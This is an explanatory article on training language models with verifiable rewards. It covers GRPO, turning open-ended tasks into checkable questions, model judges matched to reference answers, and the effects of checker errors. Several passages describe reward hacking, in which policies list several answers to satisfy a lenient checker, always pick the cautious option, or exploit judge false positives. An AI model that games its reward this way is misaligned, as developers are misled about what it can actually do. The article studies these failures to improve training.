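# Turning open-ended tasks into checkable rewards for training language models

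## What does it mean to make an open-ended task checkable?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking a likely next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a simple automatic check supplies the score, as it can in mathematics and programming. Most of what people ask for, such as a summary, a plan, or advice, has no such check. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the open-ended task with a checkable one, hoping that a model that improves at the substitute will also improve at the original.

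The underlying training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models. Earlier work mostly used scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

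### One training step

Each training step starts from a prompt, such as a maths problem whose stored answer is 18. The model being trained is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. It writes several responses to the problem, with enough randomness that they differ. A checker takes the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 18 and 0 otherwise. The update then makes the responses that scored well more likely and the others less likely.

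How far each probability moves depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. Response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses gets the *advantage*

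$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every piece of that response, and a negative one pushes it down. (Further terms in the objective limit the size of a single step and hold the policy near a reference version of itself.)

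Suppose the correct answer is 18 and four responses end in 18, 20, 12 and 20. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two of the four were right, each right response would get +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four were right, or none were, every reward would equal the mean, so the group would not change the model even though it took as much compute to produce.

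That last case is common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the update, which is zero for a unanimous group and largest for an even split. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% when each group has eight responses. By their formula, if the policy gets a question right one time in twenty, a group of four would be unanimous about 81% of the time. Designers of substitute tasks therefore have to consider difficulty as well as checkability, since a question that is far too easy or far too hard for the model gives almost no training signal.

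### Why mathematics and code suit the method

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. For mathematics, it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could find it. For competition programming, the checker compiled the code and ran it on prepared test cases. Responses that kept the required layout earned a second, equally weighted reward. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

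In both kinds of task, the part that needs checking is small compared with the work that led to it. The check takes almost no compute and returns the same verdict every time. A response can take any route, because only the final result is checked. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training against them invites reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. For the same reason, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last training stage of the final R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build.

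Even exam questions often lack answers that a simple rule can check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in real exam material had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. For questions across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

A memo, a story or a piece of advice is even harder to check, and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three good reasons. Many different outputs can be valid, a response can succeed on some dimensions of quality and fail on others, and the request often leaves the criteria unstated. A story has no right answer to store, since a second good story may share no sentence or event with the first. The worth of advice also depends on who is asking, and may only become clear months later.

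Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, describe the difficulty using two functions of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. RLVR maximises the expected value of a check, $V(x, y)$, but in an open-ended task people want a quality, $Q(x, y)$, that no available program computes.

### The three choices in a conversion

A conversion replaces an open-ended task with a related task whose result a checker can test. Whoever makes one has to choose three things:

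1. a new question, which the policy will answer instead of the original request;
2. a key, meaning the stored result that counts as correct;
3. a checker, which compares the response with the key and returns the reward.

Su and colleagues took 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions and deleted the wrong options. The bare question became the new task, and the text of the correct option became the key. Their checker was a matching judge, a language model that decides whether a response means the same as the stored answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) does the reverse. It turns open-ended material into multiple-choice questions, so the key is an option and checking takes almost no work. Wang and colleagues create the key themselves. Several copies of a model perform a task such as summarising a text, with one copy working from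 a damaged version, and the copies then vote on which had the damaged text. The key is available because the training program did the damage. In forecasting, the key does not exist when the policy answers and becomes available only once the outcome is known.

The choices of question, answer key and checker constrain one another. A key of one letter or number makes the checker trivial, but few real requests have such a short answer, so the question usually differs somewhat from the original request. Keeping the question close to the request tends to require a longer key and checking that involves something like judgement.

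The two more familiar ways of scoring open-ended work leave the task unchanged and estimate $Q$, the quality of the whole response. A reward model bases its estimate on people's past preferences, while a rubric grader (usually another language model) uses a written list of criteria. In both cases, the evaluator's errors about $Q$ carry over into the reward. Conversion changes the task so that responses can be scored on $V$ instead, which is easier to get right but may be the wrong target.

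### Where value gets lost

Some open-ended tasks are never converted into checkable ones. Nobody has an answer key for a eulogy, or for how to tell a business partner that the partnership is over. Coverage is the share of open-ended work, and of each task's value, that a conversion can check. Work outside that share contributes no reward.

Checkers also make errors. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a right response that it rejects. In GRPO, even one error can have a large effect. If all four responses in a group are wrong, a perfect checker produces no update. But if the checker accepts one of them by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four with right-or-wrong rewards. If all four are right and the checker rejects one, that response gets −1.73, and training makes the model less likely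 to produce it.

The remaining loss is the gap between the converted task and the original, which even a perfect checker does not close. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that even where outputs are objectively verifiable, the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality and does not directly account for helpfulness, safety, tone or style. A policy can therefore improve steadily on $V$ while $Q$ rises, stalls or falls, so $Q$ has to be measured separately from the training reward.

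### A worked example: the sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital asks whether to adopt a system that monitors patients' electronic records and alerts staff when sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks likely. A good response is a memo that considers the published evidence in light of the hospital's patients, staffing and current practice, and ends with a recommendation the managers can act on.

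Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was between 0.82 and 0.92. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Results varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced a great many alerts, most of them false.

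Here are three conversions of the hospital's request. The memos and the forecasting dates are invented for the purpose.

| Converted question | Key | Checks | Leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factual question:** counting every prediction separately, how many false alerts does version 2 raise for each true one? | About 24 | Knowledge of one relevant finding, or skill in locating it | Whether that number is tolerable here; every other consideration; the recommendation |
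| **Choice between two memos:** memo A says to install the system on all wards now, memo B says to test it on the hospital's own patients first. Which gives better advice? | B | Telling stronger advice from weaker when both are on the page | Writing such a memo; noticing a consideration that neither memo mentions |
| **Forecast:** on 1 March 2026, how probable is it that the US regulator clears a continuous AI sepsis monitor by 30 June 2026? | Yes or no, known by 30 June | Judgement about regulation and the state of the technology, and honesty about uncertainty | Whether the system helps patients; whether this hospital should buy it |

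The factual question looks the safest of the three, but its answer key still needs care. The figure of 24 comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which scored the same model in two ways. When each hospital stay was counted once, the area under the curve was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients later developed sepsis, or about six false flags for each correct one. When every prediction was counted separately, the area fell to 0.62 and there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. If the question left out the words "counting every prediction separately", "about six" would be a defensible answer, but the checker would reject it. Answer keys also go out of date. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which version 1 of the Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts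 were correct. A key based on that research would be wrong for the product that hospitals now use.

Someone has to decide that memo B is better than memo A. The February 2026 validation gives decent grounds for that choice, since it advises hospitals to run local validation studies and find ways to silence surplus alerts. But a hospital that has already done its local study might be right to prefer A, so the answer key is valid only if the question describes the hospital. Guessing is also a problem, because a policy that picks at random is right half the time. In a group of four random picks, all four match only one time in eight, and otherwise the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before the letter B. If the better memo is usually the more cautious one, a policy can earn most of the reward by always picking the more cautious memo, whatever else it says.

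The forecast has the cleanest answer key because no one involved in training writes it. On 12 May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026), a company that makes such a monitor, announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted it 510(k) clearance. The question therefore resolves as yes, and a forecast of 70% earns a higher reward than one of 40%. Wording matters here too, because HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reported the clearance as an approval, which is a separate and stricter route in American device law. A question about "approval" could easily have resolved wrongly.

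The larger problem with the forecast is that FDA clearance is weak evidence about whether a given hospital should buy the system. Bayesian Health itself says that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model anyway. The managers would care far more about the claim from Johns Hopkins University, where the tool originated, that it has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. A more relevant forecast would be whether this hospital's sepsis deaths will fall in the year after it installs the system. But that question takes more than a year to resolve, and it resolves only if the hospital goes ahead. Even then, the outcome wouldn't show how many patients would have died without the system, which is the comparison the advice depended on.

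## How does a model judge match answers to a reference, and does training on it work?

The reference answer to the factual question about the sepsis alert was "about 24" false alerts for each true one. A response that ends "roughly two dozen" is also right, and so is one that ends "about 4% of alerts are correct", since one true alert in 25 is 4%. A rule that searches for the number 24 rejects both responses, but a matching judge can accept them because a language model can work out that they match the reference. Su and colleagues tested whether such verdicts are good enough to train on.

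### What the judge receives and what it returns

Their 638,000 college questions, with the wrong options deleted, cover at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. They also used 773,000 school mathematics questions, whose reference answers often mix the result with an explanation or cover several sub-questions. In the test portion, these references average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level. References in GSM8K and MATH, two standard mathematics benchmarks, average about one word, so simple rules work there.

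The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the response. It is instructed to output YES if that line matches the reference, and NO if it doesn't match or is unclear or incomplete. Leaving out the rest of the response makes judging simpler and takes less compute, but the policy gets no reward for a correct answer that appears only earlier in the response.

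The binary reward is 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. The soft reward uses the judge's confidence as well. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the judge gives to the two possible outputs, then

$$r_{\text{soft}} = \begin{cases} p_{\text{yes}} & \text{if the verdict is YES} \\ 1 - p_{\text{no}} & \text{if the verdict is NO} \end{cases}$$

and an output that is neither earns 0. The two probabilities normally add up to almost 1, so both lines come to roughly $p_{\text{yes}}$. (*Generative Verifiers*, a paper from 2024, had already used the probability of a "Yes" token to score solutions, but its judge had no reference answer.)

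Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction" and four responses end in "heart attack", "cardiac ischaemia", "angina" and "stroke". The judge might give them YES probabilities of 0.95, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.02 (invented numbers). With binary rewards, where a response gets 1 if YES is the more likely verdict and 0 otherwise, the first response has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. With soft rewards, which use the probabilities themselves, the advantages are +1.55, +0.19, −0.76 and −0.98. Training then slightly reinforces "cardiac ischaemia" even though it is wrong. Soft rewards also rarely tie, so a group of four wrong answers still produces an update, based on whatever small differences there are between the judge's probabilities.

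### How a 72B judge became a 7B judge

The first judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The judge has to stay in memory alongside the policy throughout training, and *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of the approach. A smaller judge would need less memory, but policies trained with an off-the-shelf 7B judge reached only 58.8% on the mathematics test, compared with 62.7% for those trained with the 72B judge.

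Su and colleagues therefore distilled the large judge, which means training a small model to reproduce its outputs:

1. They took 20,000 questions from each of the two collections and trained a 7B policy on them by reinforcement learning, with the 72B model as judge.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each question. That gave 160,000 responses, each with a verdict from the 72B model.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict those verdicts.
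4. They left the 40,000 questions out of the later experiments.

No human labelled the examples. Because the policy was improving as it generated the responses, they range from poor to good and include some formatting noise, much like those a judge grades in a real training run. The small judge inherits the large one's mistakes because the procedure has no way to correct them.

### Results on the exam questions

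For the main comparison, Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection, using three algorithms from the same broad family as GRPO. The baseline was a rule that pays 1 if the reference text appears in the answer. These are the accuracies, in percent, on 6,000 held-out multi-subject questions:

| Algorithm | Rule, binary | 72B judge, binary | 72B judge, soft | 7B judge, binary | 7B judge, soft |
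|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.0 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

The policy scored 15.0% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning, raised that to 23.1%. Every judge-based reward beat the rule-based reward, by 1.8 to 7.0 points. The pattern was the same in mathematics, where training with RLOO and binary rewards reached 63.0% with the 7B judge and 58.5% with the rule.

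The distilled judge did about as well as its teacher. Its lead was 31.2% to 30.3%, and with 6,000 questions each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the two are hard to tell apart, though Su and colleagues call the difference significant. The evidence for soft rewards is also weaker than the best result suggests. They helped clearly with REINFORCE and somewhat with RLOO, but with REINFORCE++ they made no difference for one judge and lowered scores with the other. A soft version of the rule, which scored word overlap between answer and reference, did worse than the plain rule under all three algorithms, probably because a correct answer loses credit for every extra word.

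A longer experiment, with RLOO and binary rewards, produced the most striking numbers in the paper:

| Training examples | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject, rule | 26.2 | 24.0 | 20.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Multi-subject, 7B judge | 30.8 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics, rule | 58.2 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 61.4 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 7B judge | 63.4 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 65.0 |

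Accuracy kept rising slowly when the policy was trained with the judge, but more training with the rule eventually made the policy worse, and it lost most of its gains on the multi-subject questions. Su and colleagues report this decline but don't establish its cause. One possible cause is reward hacking, since a rule that only checks whether the reference text appears somewhere in the answer would also reward an answer that lists several possibilities. The judge is harder to exploit this way because it is instructed to require an exact match and reject anything ambiguous.

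The judge also outperformed the rule on other question collections. After training on 30,000 examples from each, the policy scored 39.8% with the judge and 29.4% with the rule on NaturalReasoning, and 44.0% with the judge and 33.9% with the rule on WebInstruct.

### The grader is the reward judge's teacher

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers behind all of these accuracies. It also served as the reward judge in some runs, and in the other judge-based runs the reward came from a 7B model trained to imitate its verdicts. So the judge-based policies, unlike the rule-based ones, were trained to satisfy the same model that later graded them, or an imitation of it.

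Su and colleagues did check this examiner against GPT-4o, a model from a different company. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They found values above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the multi-subject questions. To see what that means in practice, suppose that both graders accept a quarter of all responses. They would then agree 62.5% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on about 95.5% of responses.

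That agreement is high enough to make it unlikely that the whole result is an artefact. But kappa is an average over a set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning searches for responses that the judge accepts, so agreement measured before training may not hold afterwards. If the 72B model wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training against its verdicts (or a copy of them) will produce more answers of that kind, and the same model will then mark them as correct. The 4.5% of responses disputed in the example is also about as large as a gain of 4 or 5 points.

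The scores may also depend on how the answer is written. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model more than four times the size of the policy, scored only 26.6% on the school mathematics questions, while the untrained 7B policy scored 43.4%. The larger model's last line probably often failed to state the answer in the form the grader expected, since the model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics. If so, part of what the policies learned from the judge was to put a complete answer on the last line, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than reasoning better about medicine or law.

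The judge probably still ranks above the rule despite these caveats, because the gap was about 18 points at 100,000 examples. The size of the gap is much less certain. People or an unrelated model could grade the trained policies' outputs to show how much of it is real.

### A second training study, with a different examiner

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a different model to grade free-form test answers, and took several of their tests from established multiple-choice benchmarks. Their training questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of about five million items from educational and question-and-answer websites. They went back to the original pages and kept only questions with a human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each of these eight times, and the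 team discarded those it always got right or always got wrong, which removed both trivial and broken questions. About 230,000 remained, in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects.

Their judge has only 1.5 billion parameters. It receives the question, the reference and the short answer extracted from the response. Unlike the judge of Su and colleagues, it writes out some reasoning before its verdict. The team trained it on answers and verdicts that Gemini 2.0 produced. In one example, the reference is 4.9 J and the response is 4.9 N·m. The judge correctly accepts the response, since a joule is a newton-metre, but a rule-based checker rejects it.

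The reward also includes two penalties. A response without an identifiable final answer gets −0.5. A correct answer gets 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, with the deduction capped at 0.5. The length penalty discourages rambling and makes it less rewarding to offer several answers at once.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 47.7% to 58.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and from 29.1% to 45.3% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that require a theorem. The 14B version rose from 53.3% to 66.6% on MMLU-Pro. Test set-ups vary, so small differences between such scores may not be meaningful. *RLPR* (2025), by another team, measured General-Reasoner at 55.4% on MMLU-Pro, lower than the original score, and 52.1% on TheoremQA, which was higher.

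How much of the gain came from the judge? Ma and colleagues trained a 4B model for 120 steps with their judge and again with a rule-based checker, holding everything else fixed:

| Test | With the rule | With the judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 60.1 | +2.0 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 39.4 | +1.5 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.1 | 30.5 | +0.4 |
| Mathematics, average | 50.0 | 50.4 | +0.4 |

The judge won every row, but by two points at most. That is surprisingly little given how bad the rule was. In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the rule accepted only 22.2% and the judge 78.7%. A checker that rejected more than three quarters of the answers Gemini considered right still supported nearly as much learning. (The sample contained no answers that Gemini had rejected, so these percentages say nothing about false positives. And the judge had learned from Gemini's verdicts,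 which gives it an edge in a contest over agreement with Gemini.)

Broadening the questions mattered at least as much. When trained on only the mathematics questions, the 14B model scored 64.8% instead of 66.6% on MMLU-Pro, and 38.9% instead of 43.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a competing model that starts from the same 7B model and focuses on mathematics, scored 59.4% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above General-Reasoner, but was behind on GPQA and well behind on TheoremQA.

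The two-point advantage here is much smaller than the ones Su and colleagues found. Their shared examiner may have inflated the gap, or multiple-choice tests like MMLU-Pro may be poor at detecting improvement in free-form answers. The run here was also short, at 120 steps, and the rule's score had levelled off at around step 60 while the judge's was still rising, so a longer run might have widened the difference. These experiments can't separate the explanations, but they support the conclusion that a matching judge makes a much wider range of questions usable for training, and that the resulting policies improve on tests the judge didn't mark.

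### What the reference answer contributes

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered only 22.6% of the multi-subject questions correctly by its own grading, yet a 7B policy trained with it as the judge scored around 30%. This is possible because a judge with a reference answer only has to recognise whether two statements mean the same thing, which it can do without solving the problem.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much easier grading is with a reference answer in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They compared several graders on the same responses to hard problems from MATH, where a symbolic rule can determine whether a response is correct. They scored agreement with Scott's π, which is closely related to kappa and also subtracts chance agreement. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with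 it. Qwen3-1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with the reference, far above DeepSeek-V3 without it.

No rule can determine whether an answer in ordinary language is correct, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, using web search and calculators. The better judges that matched answers to a reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were false positives, which would reward a policy for wrong answers.

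One of the MMLU-Pro questions in the paper shows how this can happen. It asks for "the total change in entropy" when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. A model answers 2.89 J/K, and its formula and arithmetic are fine, but that is the change for the gas alone. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the reference answer is 0. A judge without the reference has to notice the word "total" and remember the surroundings. A judge with the reference only has to see that 2.89 is not 0. (It would be just as quick to reject 2.89 if the question had been about the gas and the reference were wrong.)

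That last point also limits the human comparison. The questions were often outside the researchers' expertise, so they too graded by comparing each response with the reference. Their agreement with the models shows that models can match answers, but not whether the reference is right. The comparison also covered only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options. This filter removed more than half of the material, with heavy losses in law, psychology and history, so the near-human agreement applies to the questions most suitable for matching.

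Su and colleagues tell the judge to require an exact match, while the prompt that Chandak and colleagues used also accepts a response that is more specific than the reference or adds other possible answers, as long as it covers everything in the reference. This is sensible for grading finished models, since "Labrador" should pass when the reference is "dog". But if the same prompt were used as a training reward, it might teach a policy to add alternatives in the hope that one will match. Chandak and colleagues say they did not test how well matching resists such gaming. The next section covers the errors that appear when a policy trains against a judge.

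### References in legal work

The exam questions in these studies mostly have short answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, cover a wider range, from reciting a statute to predicting a sentence and drafting an indictment, all in Chinese law. Each of their 1,331 test items contains a legal task and two responses, and the judge has to pick the one that legal annotators preferred. The judge sees the pair in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first response cannot help it. Random choice would score 50%. The team ran several judges with and without the reference answer, and these are some of the accuracies:

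| Judge | All tasks: without → with | Decisions: without → with | Writing: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 → 91.8 | 87.5 → 96.1 | 82.7 → 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 → 88.7 | 78.9 → 93.9 | 77.4 → 83.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 → 83.4 | 80.1 → 89.2 | 71.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 86.1 | 76.7 → 85.5 | 75.4 → 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 81.8 | 68.6 → 65.3 |

References helped every judge model overall, and they helped a great deal with decisions that have a definite outcome to compare with, such as predicting a court sentence. Qwen3-14B with the reference nearly equalled Claude Opus 4.7 without it. References also helped more than extra training. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% with an ordinary prompt, at most 79.0% after training on 39,000 legal preference pairs, and 82.3% with the reference and no training.

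The writing category showed no sign of the large, consistent gain seen for decisions. Three of the judges in the table improved and two got worse, and two smaller models that Huang and colleagues tested also lost a little. The category has only 124 pairs, so a shift of three or four points could easily be noise, and there is too little evidence to conclude that references harm the evaluation of legal drafting. An example of a good indictment is probably less useful as a standard because another good one could arrange its facts and arguments differently.

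Even the gains on the other tasks may be somewhat overstated. The annotators wrote their grading criteria partly from the reference answers, so a judge that sees the reference also gets a hint about how the annotators decided. The benchmark also asks judges to choose the better of two long responses, which differs from deciding whether one short answer matches a reference. Its results are therefore evidence about the value of references in general more than about any particular training reward.

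### Training without the answer key

References might be unnecessary if a judge can recognise correct answers without them. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* using mathematics, where they could check the judge against an answer key. Both work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they were evaluating.

The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that receives a problem and a response, without the correct answer, and returns a probability that the final answer is right. It gets the two options in both orders, and the reward uses the average. A small correction then makes the probabilities better calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.8 should be right about 80% of the time:

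$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

Here $p$ is the averaged probability, logit converts it to log-odds, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. The team fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 responses whose correctness was known, then kept both values fixed.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems, changing only the reward. On MATH500, a held-out set of 500 problems, the results were:

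| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge, no reference | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge, no reference | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward is an important control because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless. Here random rewards had almost no effect, so the judge's verdicts caused the gain. Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key. Its lead over training with the ordinary judge, which was built on the same model, was within the noise.

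The results were different when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the answer key scored 75.3% and the one trained with the reference-free reward scored 74.1%. The difference is not statistically significant and comes from a single run of each kind. They still treat it as a real shortfall, partly because accuracy on the training problems was also lower without the key near the end of the run, at 19.6% compared with 23.0%.

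They attribute this to the judge's overconfidence. On the hard problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, where the answer key would have given 1 and 0. But the two experiments also used different reward formulas. On the hard problems, the reference-free reward included partial credit for how far a solution got before its first error, as estimated by the same judge. An answer with a correctness probability of 0.2 and an error halfway through would earn 0.4. This partial credit raises the reward for wrong answers by design, so it explains some of the narrow margin between correct and wrong answers.

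Partial credit has an advantage when every attempt in a group fails, because the answer key then gives no signal. A third run kept the key's full reward for correct answers and used the judge only to grade the failures. It scored 75.7%, the best of the three, but its lead over the plain key was again within the noise.

The judge's size also matters. At 26B, it was about fifteen times as large as the 1.7B policy, so it may be able to handle problems that the policy usually fails. A judge the same size as the policy would have less of an advantage. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred hard answers with known verdicts. Those verdicts would have to come from an answer key or a human expert, so even this reward needs some reference answers, though far fewer than one per training question.

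## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy on hard problems with an overconfident judge, and it still improved a little, so a policy can evidently improve even when its checker makes many errors. In other experiments, training with a checker that made very few errors at the start reduced the policy's accuracy to almost zero. The outcome depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce responses that trigger the errors.

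### Errors that strike at random

The simplest case is a checker whose mistakes have nothing to do with how a response looks. It accepts a right response with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). If a response is right with probability $c$, its expected reward is

$$E[r] = c \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - c) \cdot \text{FPR} = \text{FPR} + J c, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

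The FPR term is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. That leaves $J$, the difference in average reward between right and wrong responses. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. If a checker accepts 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5 and the signal is half as strong. A checker that decides by coin toss has a $J$ of 0 and provides no training signal. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses get higher rewards than right ones on average, and training makes the policy worse.

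Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for $p$, the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines whether errors shrink or grow. As long as $J$ is positive, $p$ eventually goes to zero under this equation, and checker errors change only how long that takes.

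Dividing by $\sigma$ means that two checkers with the same $J$ can teach at different speeds. Take a question that the policy gets right one time in ten. With a perfect checker, $J/\sigma$ is about 3.3. A checker that rejects half of the right responses and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, and $J/\sigma$ is about 2.3. A checker that accepts all the right responses and half of the wrong ones also has a $J$ of 0.5, but $J/\sigma$ is only about 1.0. On hard questions, then, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do. (On easy questions it is the other way round.)

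Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. At a $J$ of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, as one would expect for a model that fails most of the problems. Training with clean rewards reached 20.8, so the noisy runs had not caught up by the time they stopped. The theory's prediction that errors only slow learning applies to training without a time limit.

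### How real training runs turned out

Those final scores come from Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. These are some of the outcomes it collects:

| Error | Training run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards |
| Rewards flipped on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Collapse |
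| Right answers that a rule rejects | Mathematics | Average of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after repairing the rejections |
| Answer keys replaced with a model's own wrong answers | Mathematics | Loss of 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong, 9.8 points with all of them wrong |
| Unit tests that miss some bugs | Programming | Training reward inflated by about 8 points, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
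| Model judge with false positives that the policy discovered | Mathematics, ten runs | Five runs collapsed |

The top row fits the theory well. Qwen2.5-7B still got most of the benefit of training with 40% of the rewards flipped, where $J$ is only 0.2, and learned nothing at 50%, where $J$ is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study in the survey, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study penalized moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy will settle at an intermediate accuracy that depends on $J$, so more training might not close the gap.

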